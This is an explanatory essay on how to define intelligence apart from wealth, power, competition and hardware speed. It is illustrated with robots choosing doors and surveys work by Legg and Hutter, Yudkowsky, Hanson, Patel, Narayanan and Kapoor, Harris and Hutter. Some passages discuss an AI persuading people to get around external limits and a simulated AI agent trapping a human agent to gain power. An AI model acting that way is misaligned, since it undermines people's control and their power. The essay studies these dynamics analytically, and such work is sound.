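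The same reply applies to Stalin. In most environments he would have no army, party or secret police, and often nobody to command. He might still do well wherever there was an organisation to climb, and it seems right to give him credit for that, since he had to rise to power in the Soviet Union. But his career was a single trial, and as one of Patel's readers pointed out, many accidents could have put some other driven person in his place.

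The post's author was only partly convinced, because "a wide range" doesn't normally mean every computable environment. A billion US dollars would have helped almost anyone, in any job or country, at any time from 1900 to 2020. Knowing when each American president was born and died helps with far fewer goals, yet it usually counts toward intelligence. The money is therefore excluded only by the boundary between agent and environment, not by the breadth of goals it helps with. The author agreed that the definition works with that boundary, but complained that Legg and Hutter didn't mention it in their collection of definitions.

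Bodily strength is harder to classify than wealth because it seems to be part of the person. In Legg and Hutter's framework, however, the agent only sends instructions, and the body that carries them out is part of the environment. The commenter argued that an algorithm can't be physically strong but might be charismatic, if it has social skills built in or learns them easily. On this view, strength and good looks are part of the environment, as money is, but the part of charm that consists of knowing what to say belongs to the agent.

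Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, worried that readers unaware of this boundary would conclude that stronger agents are more intelligent, so he reworded the definition as success at a broad range of *cognitive* tasks. The word "cognitive" excludes weightlifting, much as McCarthy's "computational" excludes muscles and tools. But we then need to say what makes a task cognitive, and it would be circular to answer that the task takes intelligence. The boundary can also be unclear. Human thinking and lifting depend on the same body, and the commenter conceded that the boundary is less clear for *embedded agents*, whose memory and computation are part of the environment they act on.

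The post suggests another test, which doesn't need this boundary. Intelligence helps an agent *choose* plans as well as carry them out, whereas wealth and charisma mainly help with carrying them out. This fits robot C, which keeps taking the nearest door whether or not it has the key. The distinction matters in practice because a well-meaning person with a harmful plan might abandon it after learning more, but a billion dollars would probably just speed the plan up.

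One of Yudkowsky's readers had already described a case in which this test gives the wrong answer. Suppose the village idiot learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He now has far more optimisation power than Einstein because he can think of an action that Einstein can't, which is to log in with that password. The password helped him choose a plan, but nobody would call him more intelligent than Einstein. Testing both men in many environments gives the right answer, because the password is useless in nearly all of them.

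### Dividing by resources

Yudkowsky answered Hanson with the word "efficient" in his definition of intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which means dividing optimisation power by the resources used. *What is Intelligence?*, a post from MIRI, the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, adopts this as an imprecise working definition. It argues that if two agents can shape the world equally well but one needs far more resources, the other seems to be doing it more intelligently.

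To apply this to the robots, we have to assign the key a value in units of battery charge. Suppose each robot uses one unit to cross the hall. Robot A, which has no key, scores 0.19 bits for reaching room 2, or 0.19 bits per unit. Robot B scores 3 bits for reaching room 8, and its ratio matches A's only if the key is valued at about 14.6 units. A lower value makes B come out as more intelligent than A, and a higher value makes it come out as less intelligent. Since A and B run the same program, they should come out as equally intelligent, but there is no reason to expect the key's actual value to be the one that gives this result.

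It is also unclear which resources to count. One commenter noted that giving him more money than he can usefully spend wouldn't make him less intelligent, but dividing by his wealth would lower his score. Another replied that we should count only the resources the task requires, since someone who can solve a problem for $5 can still solve it for $5 after receiving a million. This solves the problem of unused money, but not the problem of robot B, which does need the key to get into room 8.

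A ratio also favours agents that perform few operations. Suppose examining a door takes one operation. Robot B examines eight doors and gets 3 bits, or 0.375 bits per operation. A robot that picks a door blindly in one operation averages 1.09 bits, nearly three times as many per operation, so it would count as more intelligent.

In a larger example from Yudkowsky, one mind gets 40 bits of optimisation from a trillion operations, and another gets 80 bits from two trillion. Both get the same number of bits per operation, but he thought the second mind was probably much better designed. A comparison with blind search shows why. If each operation tests one random candidate, a trillion operations will typically yield around 40 bits, and doubling the number of operations adds only about one more. The first mind may therefore be doing no better than guessing, while a guesser would need more than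 a trillion trillion operations to match the second.

He admitted that the division was hand-waving, a way of saying "pay attention to resources used". He had wanted to avoid rating natural selection as highly as human engineers, who he thought would produce far better designs than biology if they had 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments. But that comparison gives both sides the same resources, so it doesn't require division.

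Comparing agents this way may produce only a *partial ordering*, in which some pairs have no ranking, and Yudkowsky said he might have to be content with that. A mind that gets 80 bits from one trillion operations clearly ranks above one that gets 40 bits from two trillion. His original pair can't be ranked from those figures alone, because the mind with the better result also used more operations. We could run both minds on two trillion operations, but their ranking might reverse with fewer. One commenter wondered whether a human mind with ten times the memory would work any better or would be overwhelmed.

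Other readers doubted that efficiency belongs in the definition. If a supercomputer thinks like a third-grader, and a phone with a thousandth of its resources thinks like a second-grader, most people would call the supercomputer more intelligent. Whether computing speed should count as a resource is a separate question. Also, a resource matters only when it could serve some other goal, so an agent with no other use for its key has no reason to conserve it.

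### Intelligence as one input among several

Hanson told Yudkowsky that dividing by resources "really won't do". He proposed a *production function*, which economists use to describe how output, such as a farm's wheat harvest, depends on all the inputs together, such as land, labour and fertiliser. Intelligence would be one input, and wealth another. The *marginal product* of an input is the extra output from a little more of it when the other inputs stay the same. Hanson noted that researchers already study people this way, by measuring how task performance varies with IQ while other inputs stay within a normal range.

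In the hall, the inputs are the program and the key. If we treat the number of the room as the output, we get:

| | Nearest-door program | Best-door program |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the key** | 1 | 2 |
| **With the key** | 1 | 8 |

The better program adds 1 to the output without the key and 7 with it. The key adds nothing to the output of a robot that takes the nearest door, but adds 6 if the robot takes the best one. Each input adds more when the other is present, so we can't simply divide one by the other.

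For the same reason, we can't give a single figure for how much of robot B's success is due to its program. B's output is 7 higher than that of a robot with the worse program and no key. If we improve the program first, it contributes 1 and the key contributes 6. If we add the key first, the key contributes nothing and the program contributes all 7. Averaging the results from the two orders would credit the program with 4 and the key with 3, but this is a convention for sharing credit, not a measurement of anything in the robot.

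Intelligence is also an unusual input because it can be reused. *Why intelligence isn't a thing* describes it as a capacity of AI systems and "a resource for solving problems", but also points out that each model can be copied and run millions of times. Running a model uses up time and electricity, but not the model itself.

Yudkowsky's main objection was that production functions need a way to value outputs. Economists can use market prices, but it's unclear how to value a hypothesis, a new drug or an economic rescue plan that an AI produces. Even if a plan is worth whatever people will pay for it, someone has to decide how much to pay, and he warned that a society with stupid hedge funds ends up with stupid valuations. An AI has to make such judgements itself, so we can't take them for granted when we measure how good it is.

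Looking at how an AI trades off its own resources doesn't solve this. Omohundro observed that an ideally organised AI would balance its resources so that moving a little computing power from one task to another would bring no benefit. Its choices would then reveal what each resource was worth to it. But if a mind treats one unit of memory as equal to two units of processing, we can't tell whether memory is really twice as useful or the mind is bad at using its processors.

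Yudkowsky also thought that production diagrams don't hold for creative agents, because these agents can change the process a diagram describes. If a factory's output depends on how fast its clerks fill in forms, for example, an intelligent manager may abolish the forms. He thought an AI or an economy might replace money, which would leave economists without a unit of account. He also warned against extrapolating from the market value of human IQ, since that data covers only differences between humans and leaves out larger ones, such as the difference between a human and a chimpanzee.

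Hanson granted that a production function leaves things out but still thought it much closer to reality than division. He seems to be right, because the function lets us say that a key increases what a robot achieves without saying that the key improves the robot's program. But it doesn't identify which inputs are intelligence. Hanson called that a particular challenge, and he wasn't sure how to extend the method from people to arbitrary systems.

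### Wealth as evidence of intelligence

Wealth may be a sign of intelligence rather than part of it. A 2026 forum proposal defines intelligence as "adaptive control of energy through information". A mathematician uses far less energy in several days' work than a bomb releases in an instant, but she directs hers in response to what she learns and the bomb doesn't. The proposal compares power to the size of the river you can move, and intelligence to how well you can direct it where it should go.

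On this account, a child is intelligent before she controls much, and a poor society may be more intelligent than a rich but stagnant one. Over a long enough period, though, intelligent agents usually become able to secure, store and direct resources. A squirrel storing nuts and a beaver building a dam both use energy now to gain more control later. The proposal therefore separates *intrinsic intelligence*, the quality of a system's policy, from *effective intelligence*, the amount of energy and resources it can steer. An AI model that receives internet access and a budget gains a great deal of effective intelligence but almost no intrinsic intelligence.

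The period may have to be very long. Suppose one agent starts with $100 and increases its wealth by 2% a year, while another starts with $1 and increases its wealth by 10% a year. The second agent is much better at gaining resources, but it takes 61 years to become richer than the first. Ranking them by wealth before then would put them in the wrong order.

Measuring how fast an agent's wealth grows, instead of how much it has, removes the advantage of a head start but not the other problems. An impatient agent may prefer to spend what it has, a lucky one may grow quickly for a while, and a capable one may grow slowly because rivals took what it needed first. Human history is also a problem for this measure. For hundreds of thousands of years, people were intelligent without being much more powerful than chimpanzees. Their most important technologies began to accumulate only in the last few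 thousand years, apparently because their culture changed, not their innate ability. So resources are some evidence that an agent is intelligent, but a lack of them is poor evidence that it isn't.

### Power that comes from other people

Patel thinks the link between intelligence and power is weak even among the most powerful people. He thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy are misleading examples because they were designed to reward strategic reasoning. Real power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the US government, which gives him a lot of authority, as legitimate. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract concepts, Patel suspects it is less closely related to extreme power than height is.

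Patel thinks the connection is stronger for whole societies. Following the economist Garett Jones, he writes that a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with their income, while a country's average IQ is strongly correlated with how well the country does. Jones explains this by arguing that intelligent people benefit those around them, such as by cooperating and saving more. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but Britain gained an empire partly because it had many people like him. The correlation across countries is weaker evidence than Patel suggests, since wealth also pays for schools and nutrition that raise test scores.

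From this, Patel concludes that making AI better at tasks such as coding won't necessarily make it powerful. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone.

Several of his readers thought he had shown only that intelligence isn't sufficient for power. One asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president, and whether Trump would achieve more with ten extra IQ points. Intelligence can be an important input even though charisma, ambition and a taste for risk also matter. Another reader thought the extra points would have made Trump less effective, because televised politics rewards instinct over reasoning. In Hanson's terms, these readers disagree about the marginal product of intelligence for one politician, which could differ for a physicist or a general.

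Other readers questioned whether comparisons between humans tell us much about AI. People are so similar in intelligence that they have to rely on one another, and differences in authority can easily outweigh differences in ability. The gap between people and a much more capable AI might be more like the gap between people and lions. One reader imagined thousands of nearly identical copies of an AI with the same goals. The copies might cooperate from the start, whereas a human leader has to win people's cooperation. That would weaken Patel's argument considerably, although the copies would still need machines to run on and some way to affect the outside world.

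The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a conclusion similar to Patel's in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that relying on the word "intelligence" has clouded thinking about advanced AI (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). They replace it with two concepts, capability and power, and argue that even very capable AI would leave people and organisations mostly in control.

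Narayanan and Kapoor restate the argument in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). Many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. A hospital, for example, may have to change its rules and retrain its staff before a better diagnostic program makes any difference. They think the same would hold for an AI that could improve itself.

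They also deny that biology fixes human ability. The writer Scott Alexander had objected that there was no reason for evolution on the African savannah to make people the best possible forecasters. They answered that people owe their special abilities to their mastery of tools, which now include AI, so better AI can make people more capable too. This makes it harder to separate an agent from its possessions, since a person's tools would count toward what that person can do. But a tool would count only if the agent had mastered it, so robot C's key still would not count, because robot C owns it but gets nothing from it.

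Robot A fits their picture well. It already makes the best choice available, so comparing doors better won't get it past room 2. But a program that could persuade the builders to lend it a key would reach room 8. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are wrong, an AI could use its capability to get around some of the external limits. The builders might also lend the key without such persuasion, because a robot that can open more doors is more useful to them.

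## What happens when agents compete for the same resources?

Now suppose robots A and B enter the hall together. Neither has a key, but one hangs on the wall, and the robot that gets it keeps it. Each robot is told to enter a room drawn at random from the eight, and every room is big enough for both. Either robot alone would take the key and always reach its room. When they are together, the robot without the key succeeds only if its room is 1 or 2, which happens one time in four.

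The robots run the same program, but A starts closer to the key and gets it 70% of the time. A therefore reaches its room with a probability of 0.7 + (0.3 × 0.25) = 0.775, and B with a probability of 0.3 + (0.7 × 0.25) = 0.475. A's arrival has cut B's chance of success by more than half, even though B's program, body and orders haven't changed. In a shared environment, an agent's control depends on what the other agents do.

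### Choosing the rivals

One option is to hold the rival fixed and treat it as part of the environment. The measures for single agents then still apply, and B's control is 0.475 given this particular A. But a good result against one rival may take very little ability. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) proves that no single environment without chance can serve as a measure of intelligence. In such an environment, a second agent could earn the same reward as the first by repeating its moves without observing anything. For example, if a chess program always gives the same replies, someone who memorises one winning game can beat it every time without understanding chess.

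Averaging over a population of rivals makes memorised games much less useful, but someone has to choose the population. If B gets the key 90% of the time against slow robots and 10% of the time against fast ones, it reaches its room with probability 0.925 against the slow robots and 0.325 against the fast. Its average could be anywhere between those two values, depending on the mix of slow and fast robots.

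We could compare agents in pairs instead of choosing a population. Agent A would rank above agent B if A did better when they met. This works for two robots but can fail for three, because A might beat B, B might beat C, and C might beat A.

### Rankings that form a cycle

Suppose the robots play rock-paper-scissors for the key and toss a coin if they draw. One robot always plays rock, another always plays paper and a third always plays scissors. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, so we can't rank the three robots.

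*Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests* (Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo, 2014) uses a cycle like this to show that a test can distinguish agents without grading them. The paper proposes checking how many sets of three agents fit into a strict order. A cycle fails this check, but so do three agents that always tie, even though their results don't contradict each other. The paper therefore adds a second check that allows ties, which a cycle also fails.

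Averaging over a population does produce a scale, but the order depends on who is in the population. These are the robots' chances of reaching a random room:

| Robot always plays | Equal numbers of each rival | 60% scissors, 20% each of the others | 60% rock, 20% each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.625 | 0.775 | 0.625 |
| Paper | 0.625 | 0.475 | 0.775 |
| Scissors | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.475 |

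Rating systems have the same limitation. The Elo system, best known from chess, gives each player a rating and predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. If X scores 70% against Y, and Y scores 70% against Z, Elo predicts that X will score about 84% against Z. If the three form a cycle, however, X loses to Z. When rock, paper and scissors play each other equally often, they all get the same rating, so Elo predicts an even chance in games whose winner is certain.

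So a rating records a player's average success but not who beats whom. It also has no fixed zero. If all the players improve but still beat each other just as often as before, their ratings stay the same.

A more capable robot could escape this cycle by remembering each rival's last move and playing whatever beats it. It would then win every game after the first against all three robots. But a rival that knew this could predict the robot's next move and beat it. *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) describes an extreme case, in which a predator tries to predict where its prey will go while the prey tries to predict the predator. The better predictor has the advantage. But if both can learn any pattern that a computer could produce, there may be decisions that neither can make in a finite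 time.

### Filling a test with other agents

Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure includes environments with opponents, but it gives simple environments most of the weight. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that for most ways of measuring simplicity, the chance of drawing an environment that contains other agents is almost zero. They propose the *Darwin-Wallace distribution*, which fills the test environments with agents that have already done well among other agents.

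The process starts by drawing an environment and several agents at random, with simpler ones more likely. All the agents have the same body, so only their behaviour differs. They interact, and each agent has an average reward *R* between −1 and 1, which determines its chance of dying at each step:

chance of dying = δ × (1 − *R*) ÷ 2 + ε

The constants δ and ε are small. If δ is 0.1 and ε is 0.01, the most successful agent possible has a 1% chance of dying and the least successful has an 11% chance. New agents replace the dead ones. A new environment also occasionally replaces the old one while the agents stay, which favours agents that can adapt over those that suit only one environment. The longer the process runs, the more likely the test is to contain agents that cope well with each other.

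Nobody can compute this distribution exactly, because it uses the length of the shortest program for each agent and environment. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore suggest approximating it with a series of tests. After each test, testers would remove the agents that scored worst, add some new ones and use the survivors to build the next test. A very intelligent agent might fail an early test full of simple agents, but it could enter again later.

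This addresses a circular problem, since we need to know how intelligent the opponents are to know how hard a test is. But populations can still cycle. If most survivors play rock, paper will do well in the next round, and then scissors, so later populations may differ from earlier ones without being better. The result also depends on the number of agents and how long the process runs, so there are infinitely many versions of the measure.

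### Three learning algorithms in company

People and fairly simple learning algorithms had scored similarly on an earlier test without social interaction. In *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012) investigated how the algorithms would perform if the test included other agents.

Each environment had nine cells with random connections. Two characters, Good and Evil, moved in repeating patterns and left positive and negative rewards behind. A reward lost half its value at each step until an agent entered the cell and collected it, and agents in the same cell split the reward. Scores could range from −1 to 1, and a lone agent moving at random would average 0.

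The three algorithms were Q-learning, SARSA and QV-learning. Q-learning keeps a table that estimates how valuable each action is in each situation. SARSA also takes into account the action the agent chooses next, and QV-learning keeps a second set of estimates for how valuable each situation is. The other agents were a random one, a "trivial follower" that moved to Good's cell whenever that cell was adjacent, and an "oracle" that had advance access to Good's next move.

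When each agent was alone, the oracle did very well and the follower scored slightly above 0.5. The three algorithms learned slowly and only began to approach the follower's score after 10,000 steps. When all six agents competed, the oracle and the follower scored lower than they had alone, the random agent fell below 0, and the three algorithms did just as badly.

The algorithms had trouble because their tables treated each arrangement of agents as a new situation. Each additional agent can be in any of nine cells, so five of them can multiply the number of situations by up to 59,049. The strong competitors weren't the main cause, since the algorithms still scored less than 0.02 after 10,000 steps without the oracle and the follower. When Insa-Cabrera and colleagues also removed the random agent and allowed 100,000 steps, Q-learning and SARSA approached 0.2 and QV-learning reached about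 0.1.

In the cooperative version, every agent received the average of all the agents' rewards. With all six agents present, the algorithms again did poorly. With only the three algorithms and the random agent, the algorithms did worse than when they competed, because an agent could not easily tell whether its own action or another agent's had produced the reward. Without the random agent, they did slightly better than in competition, and SARSA benefited most.

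Insa-Cabrera and colleagues also had a team of two Q-learning agents compete against a team of two SARSA agents. The teams did about equally well, but in each team one agent usually scored around 0.13 and the other close to 0.

These experiments show that an agent can lose control to others that aren't trying to take it, or even to do anything. But the size of the effect is partly due to the tables. A program that treated similar arrangements alike would have less to learn, so the collapse is better evidence about these algorithms than about competition in general.

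### Defining social intelligence

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo's definition of *social intelligence* lets a tester specify the rivals and partners explicitly:

social intelligence of π = sum over μ, *i* and *l* of *w*(μ) × *w*(*i*) × *w*(*l*) × *R*

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, *i* is the agent's position in it and *l* is a line-up of other agents that fill the remaining positions. *R* is the agent's expected average reward, and each *w* is a weight the tester chooses. Positions belong to the same team if they always receive the same reward. The formula measures control against fixed rivals if all the weight is on one environment, position and line-up, and average control over a population if the weight is spread over many line-ups.

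Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo call social intelligence a relative property and don't claim that one set of weights is correct, but they suggest ways to tell whether a test is social. Suppose two agents explore separate mazes and the one that does better receives the other's reward. Their rewards are opposed, but neither agent can affect what the other does, so the test requires no social ability. A useful test should make an agent's actions and rewards depend on who else is present. It should also reward anticipation, which they measure by comparing how well an agent does against a predictable opponent with how well it does against a random one.

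### Conflict between unrelated goals

Agents may get in each other's way even if their goals are unrelated. Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, studied this by extending POWER to two agents. POWER is the average value an agent could obtain over many possible goals. The software he used later became an open-source toolkit, POWERplay.

The agents, H and A, represent a human and a powerful AI. H first learns the best policy for each of many random goals in an environment where A isn't yet pursuing any goal. Harris then freezes H's policies and trains A to respond to them as well as possible, for many random goals of its own. In each state, A's POWER is the average future reward it gets from its best responses. H's POWER is the average future reward it gets from its frozen policies when A responds this way. Both use the same scaling as the single-agent measure.

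Keeping H's policy fixed avoids the difficulty of defining the best policy for two agents at once, when each agent's best policy depends on the other's and there may be several stable combinations. But it also means that H can't adapt to A. H's POWER therefore reflects how well it does with its existing policy, which may be much less than the best it could do.

Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, placed the agents in a maze with 31 open cells and drew their goals independently. They calculated both agents' POWER for every combination of positions and measured the correlation. A negative correlation means that positions with high POWER for one agent tend to have low POWER for the other:

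| | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted agents (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The correlation was negative in all four cases. For instance, when short-sighted agents could share cells, moving A from a corridor to a junction reduced H's POWER from 0.680 to 0.653, because A had more moves at the junction.

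A's freedom harms H even though they can walk through each other, because a goal in these experiments assigns a value to each *combination* of positions, so H may care where A is standing. If each agent cared only about its own position, and neither could block the other, H's POWER wouldn't depend on A. The agents' goals are statistically unrelated, but each goal concerns the positions of both agents.

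Forbidding the agents to share a cell weakened the conflict between short-sighted agents and strengthened it between far-sighted ones. Short-sighted agents both lost POWER when they were next to each other, so they had a common interest in staying apart. When the agents were far-sighted, A could trap H in a dead-end corridor, and A's POWER was highest exactly where it had this option. Harris and simonsdsuo noticed that this effect appeared quite abruptly once γ rose above about 0.9.

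To block the corridor, A has to stand at its entrance and give up some of its own moves. A commenter gave another example of gaining by giving up options. Suppose a buyer and a seller would both accept any price between $5,000 and $10,000 for a car. If the buyer makes a binding public promise to pay no more than $5,000, the seller's best choice is to accept $5,000. An agent on its own can ignore an extra option, so having one never makes it worse off, but an extra option can hurt an agent when a rival knows about it. Harris replied that being able to make such a promise is valuable, but whether making it helps depends on the situation.

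### One person's power when others also act

Heitzig and Potham propose a measure that doesn't assume people choose perfectly or that one agent dominates the other. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, want an AI to increase people's power without having to know their actual goals. They start with a set of goals a person might have and estimate the person's chance of attaining each one, with a discount for delay. The estimate uses a model of how people behave, including their mistakes, and averages other people's behaviour over the goals *they* might have. With the exponent that Heitzig and Potham suggest, the person's power in bits is:

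power = log₂ (sum over goals of chance of attaining the goal²)

Squaring the chances gives more credit for goals the person can attain reliably. Someone who can choose any of *k* goals and be certain of attaining it has log₂ *k* bits.

We can apply this to the robots by treating each room as a possible goal and ignoring delay. B has 3 bits of power when it is alone. When A is present, B is certain of reaching rooms 1 and 2 but has only a 0.3 chance of reaching each of the other six, so its power is log₂ (2 + 6 × 0.09), or about 1.34 bits. A has about 2.30 bits. Robot C, which takes the nearest door regardless of its orders, has 0 bits of power even if it owns the key, whereas its empowerment would be 3 bits.

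Averaging over other agents' goals matters if their behaviour depends on what they want. Suppose A takes the key only when it needs to, as it does for six of its eight possible rooms. B's chance of reaching a locked room then rises to 0.475, and its power to about 1.75 bits. B gains this power without doing anything, just as it lost power when A arrived.

Heitzig and Potham didn't investigate people's ability to influence each other's power, which in the hall example would include B's ability to persuade A to leave the key. They do mention that one could measure a group's collective power by the shared goals its members can attain together.

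### Cooperation and groups

Agents can also increase each other's control by cooperating. If both robots take the key only when they need it, A's chance of reaching its room rises from 0.775 to about 0.831 and B's from 0.475 to about 0.606. If the robot that gets the key first opens its own door and then passes the key on, both always succeed, so sharing the hall reduces neither robot's control.

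Ranking agents by who does better can even reward an agent for hindering another. Suppose B takes the key only when it needs it, but A always takes it. A's chance of success is still 0.831, while B's falls back to 0.475. A's lead has grown, although A reaches its room no more often than before. If intelligence is the capacity to bring about what one prefers, A deserves no extra credit for this unless it wanted B to fail.

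Research on children and apes also suggests that cooperation should count toward intelligence. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues cite a comparison in which chimpanzees and human children had similar skills with space, quantities and causes, but the children were better at dealing with others. They also cite work that attributes the difference between humans and apes to skills and motives for complex cooperation as well as competition. A test in which every gain is someone else's loss would leave out much of this cooperation, although three or more players could still form alliances.

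Cooperation makes it harder to say whose ability produced a result. If robots A and B are a team and receive the same reward, we can't tell from their scores which one fetched the key and which one only followed the other through the door. Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, argue that intelligence belongs to an agent together with its context, not to the agent alone. They define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks, and argue that an agent will generally not perform equally well if its tools, surroundings or companions change.

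Barack and Jaegle use the analogy of a circuit made of a battery, a wire and a socket. The whole circuit will light a bulb if someone screws one in, but no part can do this alone. They conclude that we should analyse an individual's intelligence through its role in a group and its contribution to the group's success, and that we can't measure all agents on a single scale.

We can compare two batteries by putting each in the same circuit and seeing which makes the bulb brighter. Under Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo's definition, we can compare agents in the same way, by leaving one place in a line-up empty and trying different agents in it. If one agent did better in nearly every line-up, it would be reasonable to call it more capable, even though it never achieved anything alone. If their ranking changed with the line-up, as it does for rock, paper and scissors, there would be no single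 scale of capability.

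## Does faster hardware make an agent more intelligent?

A robot may beat a rival to a key because its computer works out the route sooner. Speed can also matter to a robot on its own. Suppose all eight rooms are unlocked, but the doors close eight seconds after the robot learns which room to enter. Program P takes 2 seconds to calculate a route to room 1, 4 seconds for room 2, and so on up to 16 seconds for room 8. Program Q has stored routes to rooms 3 to 8 and looks them up almost instantly, but it cannot find rooms 1 and 2. If we ignore walking time, P can reach four of the rooms in time and Q can reach six.

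A machine that runs twice as fast halves P's calculation times, so P now reaches all eight rooms. Q still reaches six. If we count a room as available only when the robot would get there in time, we get:

| Program | Slow machine | Fast machine |
|---|---|---|
| P | 4 rooms, 2 bits | 8 rooms, 3 bits |
| Q | 6 rooms, 2.58 bits | 6 rooms, 2.58 bits |

Q gives its robot more control on the slow machine, and P does on the fast one, so we can't rank the two programs without knowing which machine will run them.

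We also need to know the time limit. If the doors stayed open for 16 seconds, P would reach all eight rooms even on the slow machine, and with no time limit it would beat Q on any machine. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence has no such time limit because the environment waits for the agent to act.

### Faster or better

On a mailing list in September 1996, Hanson described the view that if we speed up brains, "those are just faster brains of the same intelligence". On this view, better concepts only give a brain more knowledge, not more intelligence. Anyone who believes this has to think that intelligence has some central quality besides speed and knowledge. Hanson suggested that there might not be much else. In that case, minds that could redesign their own hardware would get one big jump in speed, followed by diminishing returns once they had found the easy improvements.

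A reader took the "same intelligence" view to be Hanson's own, but Hanson explained that he had been paraphrasing a view he disagreed with. He said the intelligence of the world economy obviously depends on the number of people, the speed of their brains and what they know. If we could copy human minds onto computers, the same money would buy either a few fast minds or many slow ones. Hanson guessed that many slow minds would usually do the research, since the cost of brain speed matters more than the speed of any one brain. He expected the biggest change to come from copying, because a copy already knows everything the original had to learn.

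By 2008 Hanson doubted that "intelligence" was among our best concepts for describing software. A single factor explains much of the variation in how well people solve problems, but programs may not vary in the same way. P and Q support his doubt, because we can describe them completely by what they have stored and how long they take to calculate the rest. Calling one of them more intelligent doesn't obviously add anything to that description.

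The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word "superintelligence" for both speed and quality, but distinguishes between them. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of a chapter from his book *Superintelligence*, explains that a *speed superintelligence* does what a human can do, only faster, while a *quality superintelligence* can carry out intellectual tasks that humans can't manage in practice. On the slow machine, P lacks speed, whereas Q lacks quality because it has no route to room 1 however fast its machine is.

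Speed can eventually produce quality, though. Bostrom distinguishes what a mind can do now, its *direct reach*, from what it could do after creating a more suitable mind, its *indirect reach*. He thinks the different kinds of superintelligence have the same indirect reach. For example, a robot could run P overnight and store all eight routes, and the next day it would be as quick as Q but have none of Q's gaps. But if the doors close in eight seconds and the robot has had no chance to prepare, it is limited to its direct reach.

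More hardware can also mean more minds instead of faster ones. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. Someone who thought and acted ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching in parallel might finish only a little sooner than one. A commenter estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, and blamed the way science is organised. A physicist who worked on graphene thought the problems had become harder. He had published a simple experiment, and each later one had to be much more complicated. If either is right, we can't assume that a thousand times as many minds would make a thousand times as many discoveries.

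### A speed-up seen from inside and outside

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) imagined a society of minds running as software in a virtual world. If faster computers sped up the minds and their surroundings equally, the inhabitants wouldn't notice. If they could see our world, we would seem slower to them but not dumber. We could at first record their activities and study them in slow motion, but we would fall further behind. Eventually their world might look like random noise to us, partly because perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from noise.

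The same is true in the hall. If the robot's machine runs twice as fast but the doors close after four seconds instead of eight, P still reaches four rooms, because the machine's speed affects what the robot can do only relative to the speed of the environment.

Hutter used this to examine an argument Yudkowsky made in 1996. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and AIs as capable as humans take over the research. After two years their speed doubles, so they need only one year for the next doubling, six months for the one after that, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + … equals 4, their speed would become infinite after four years if physics allowed it. Hutter calls this a *speed explosion* and points out that it needn't be an intelligence explosion.

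He also considered what happens if we speed up only the agent or only its environment. Speeding up the environment has the same effect as slowing down the agent, but it can help an agent that has been waiting for information. For example, someone with slow colleagues would get more done if those colleagues answered sooner. Speeding up only the agent gives it more time to think about each observation, which should improve its decisions up to a point, but it doesn't supply new observations. In the ring of doors, a robot that can't read the motor's position averages 1.09 bits however long it thinks.

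Extra speed also doesn't help an agent that already plays perfectly. A simple program can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a faster computer can't improve its results. Perfect play at chess is still far out of reach, so faster machines can keep improving results there.

Whether faster hardware makes an agent more intelligent depends on its program. Many AI programs use *anytime algorithms*, which produce better answers the longer they run. Hutter notes that in realistic learning problems, these algorithms usually stop improving before they reach the best possible answer. Q stops improving immediately because it has nothing to calculate, while P improves until it can reach every room.

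Hutter asked whether the faster of two programs that always give the same output for the same input is more intelligent. He didn't settle the question, and thought it was hard to draw a clear boundary between speed and intelligence. If intelligence is control, the answer depends on the environment. The faster program has more control if an output can come too late to have its effect, but both have the same control if the environment doesn't change until the program responds.

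Intelligence involves more than speed. Hutter points out that humans are more intelligent than dogs, not just faster, even if we can't say exactly why. A dog given a thousand years to study a chess position wouldn't find the right move.

### Finding the best program for a machine

We can hold the machine fixed instead of trying to remove it from the comparison. In the mid-1990s, Russell and Subramanian proposed in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that AI researchers look for the best program that a given machine can run. They were responding to theories of rationality that ignore how long decisions take. For example, a chess program might be certain to find the right move eventually but take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

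They call a program *bounded-optimal* if no other program would do better on the same machine in the same environments:

best program = the *l* in *L*(*M*) that maximises *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*)

*M* is the machine, *L*(*M*) is the set of programs it can run, and *E* is the set of environments, with a probability for each. *V* is the expected utility of what happens when *M* runs program *l*. At least one program must have the highest *V*, because the machine can hold only finitely many. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power of 67,108,864 different programs, and at least one of them must play tournament chess as well as the computer can.

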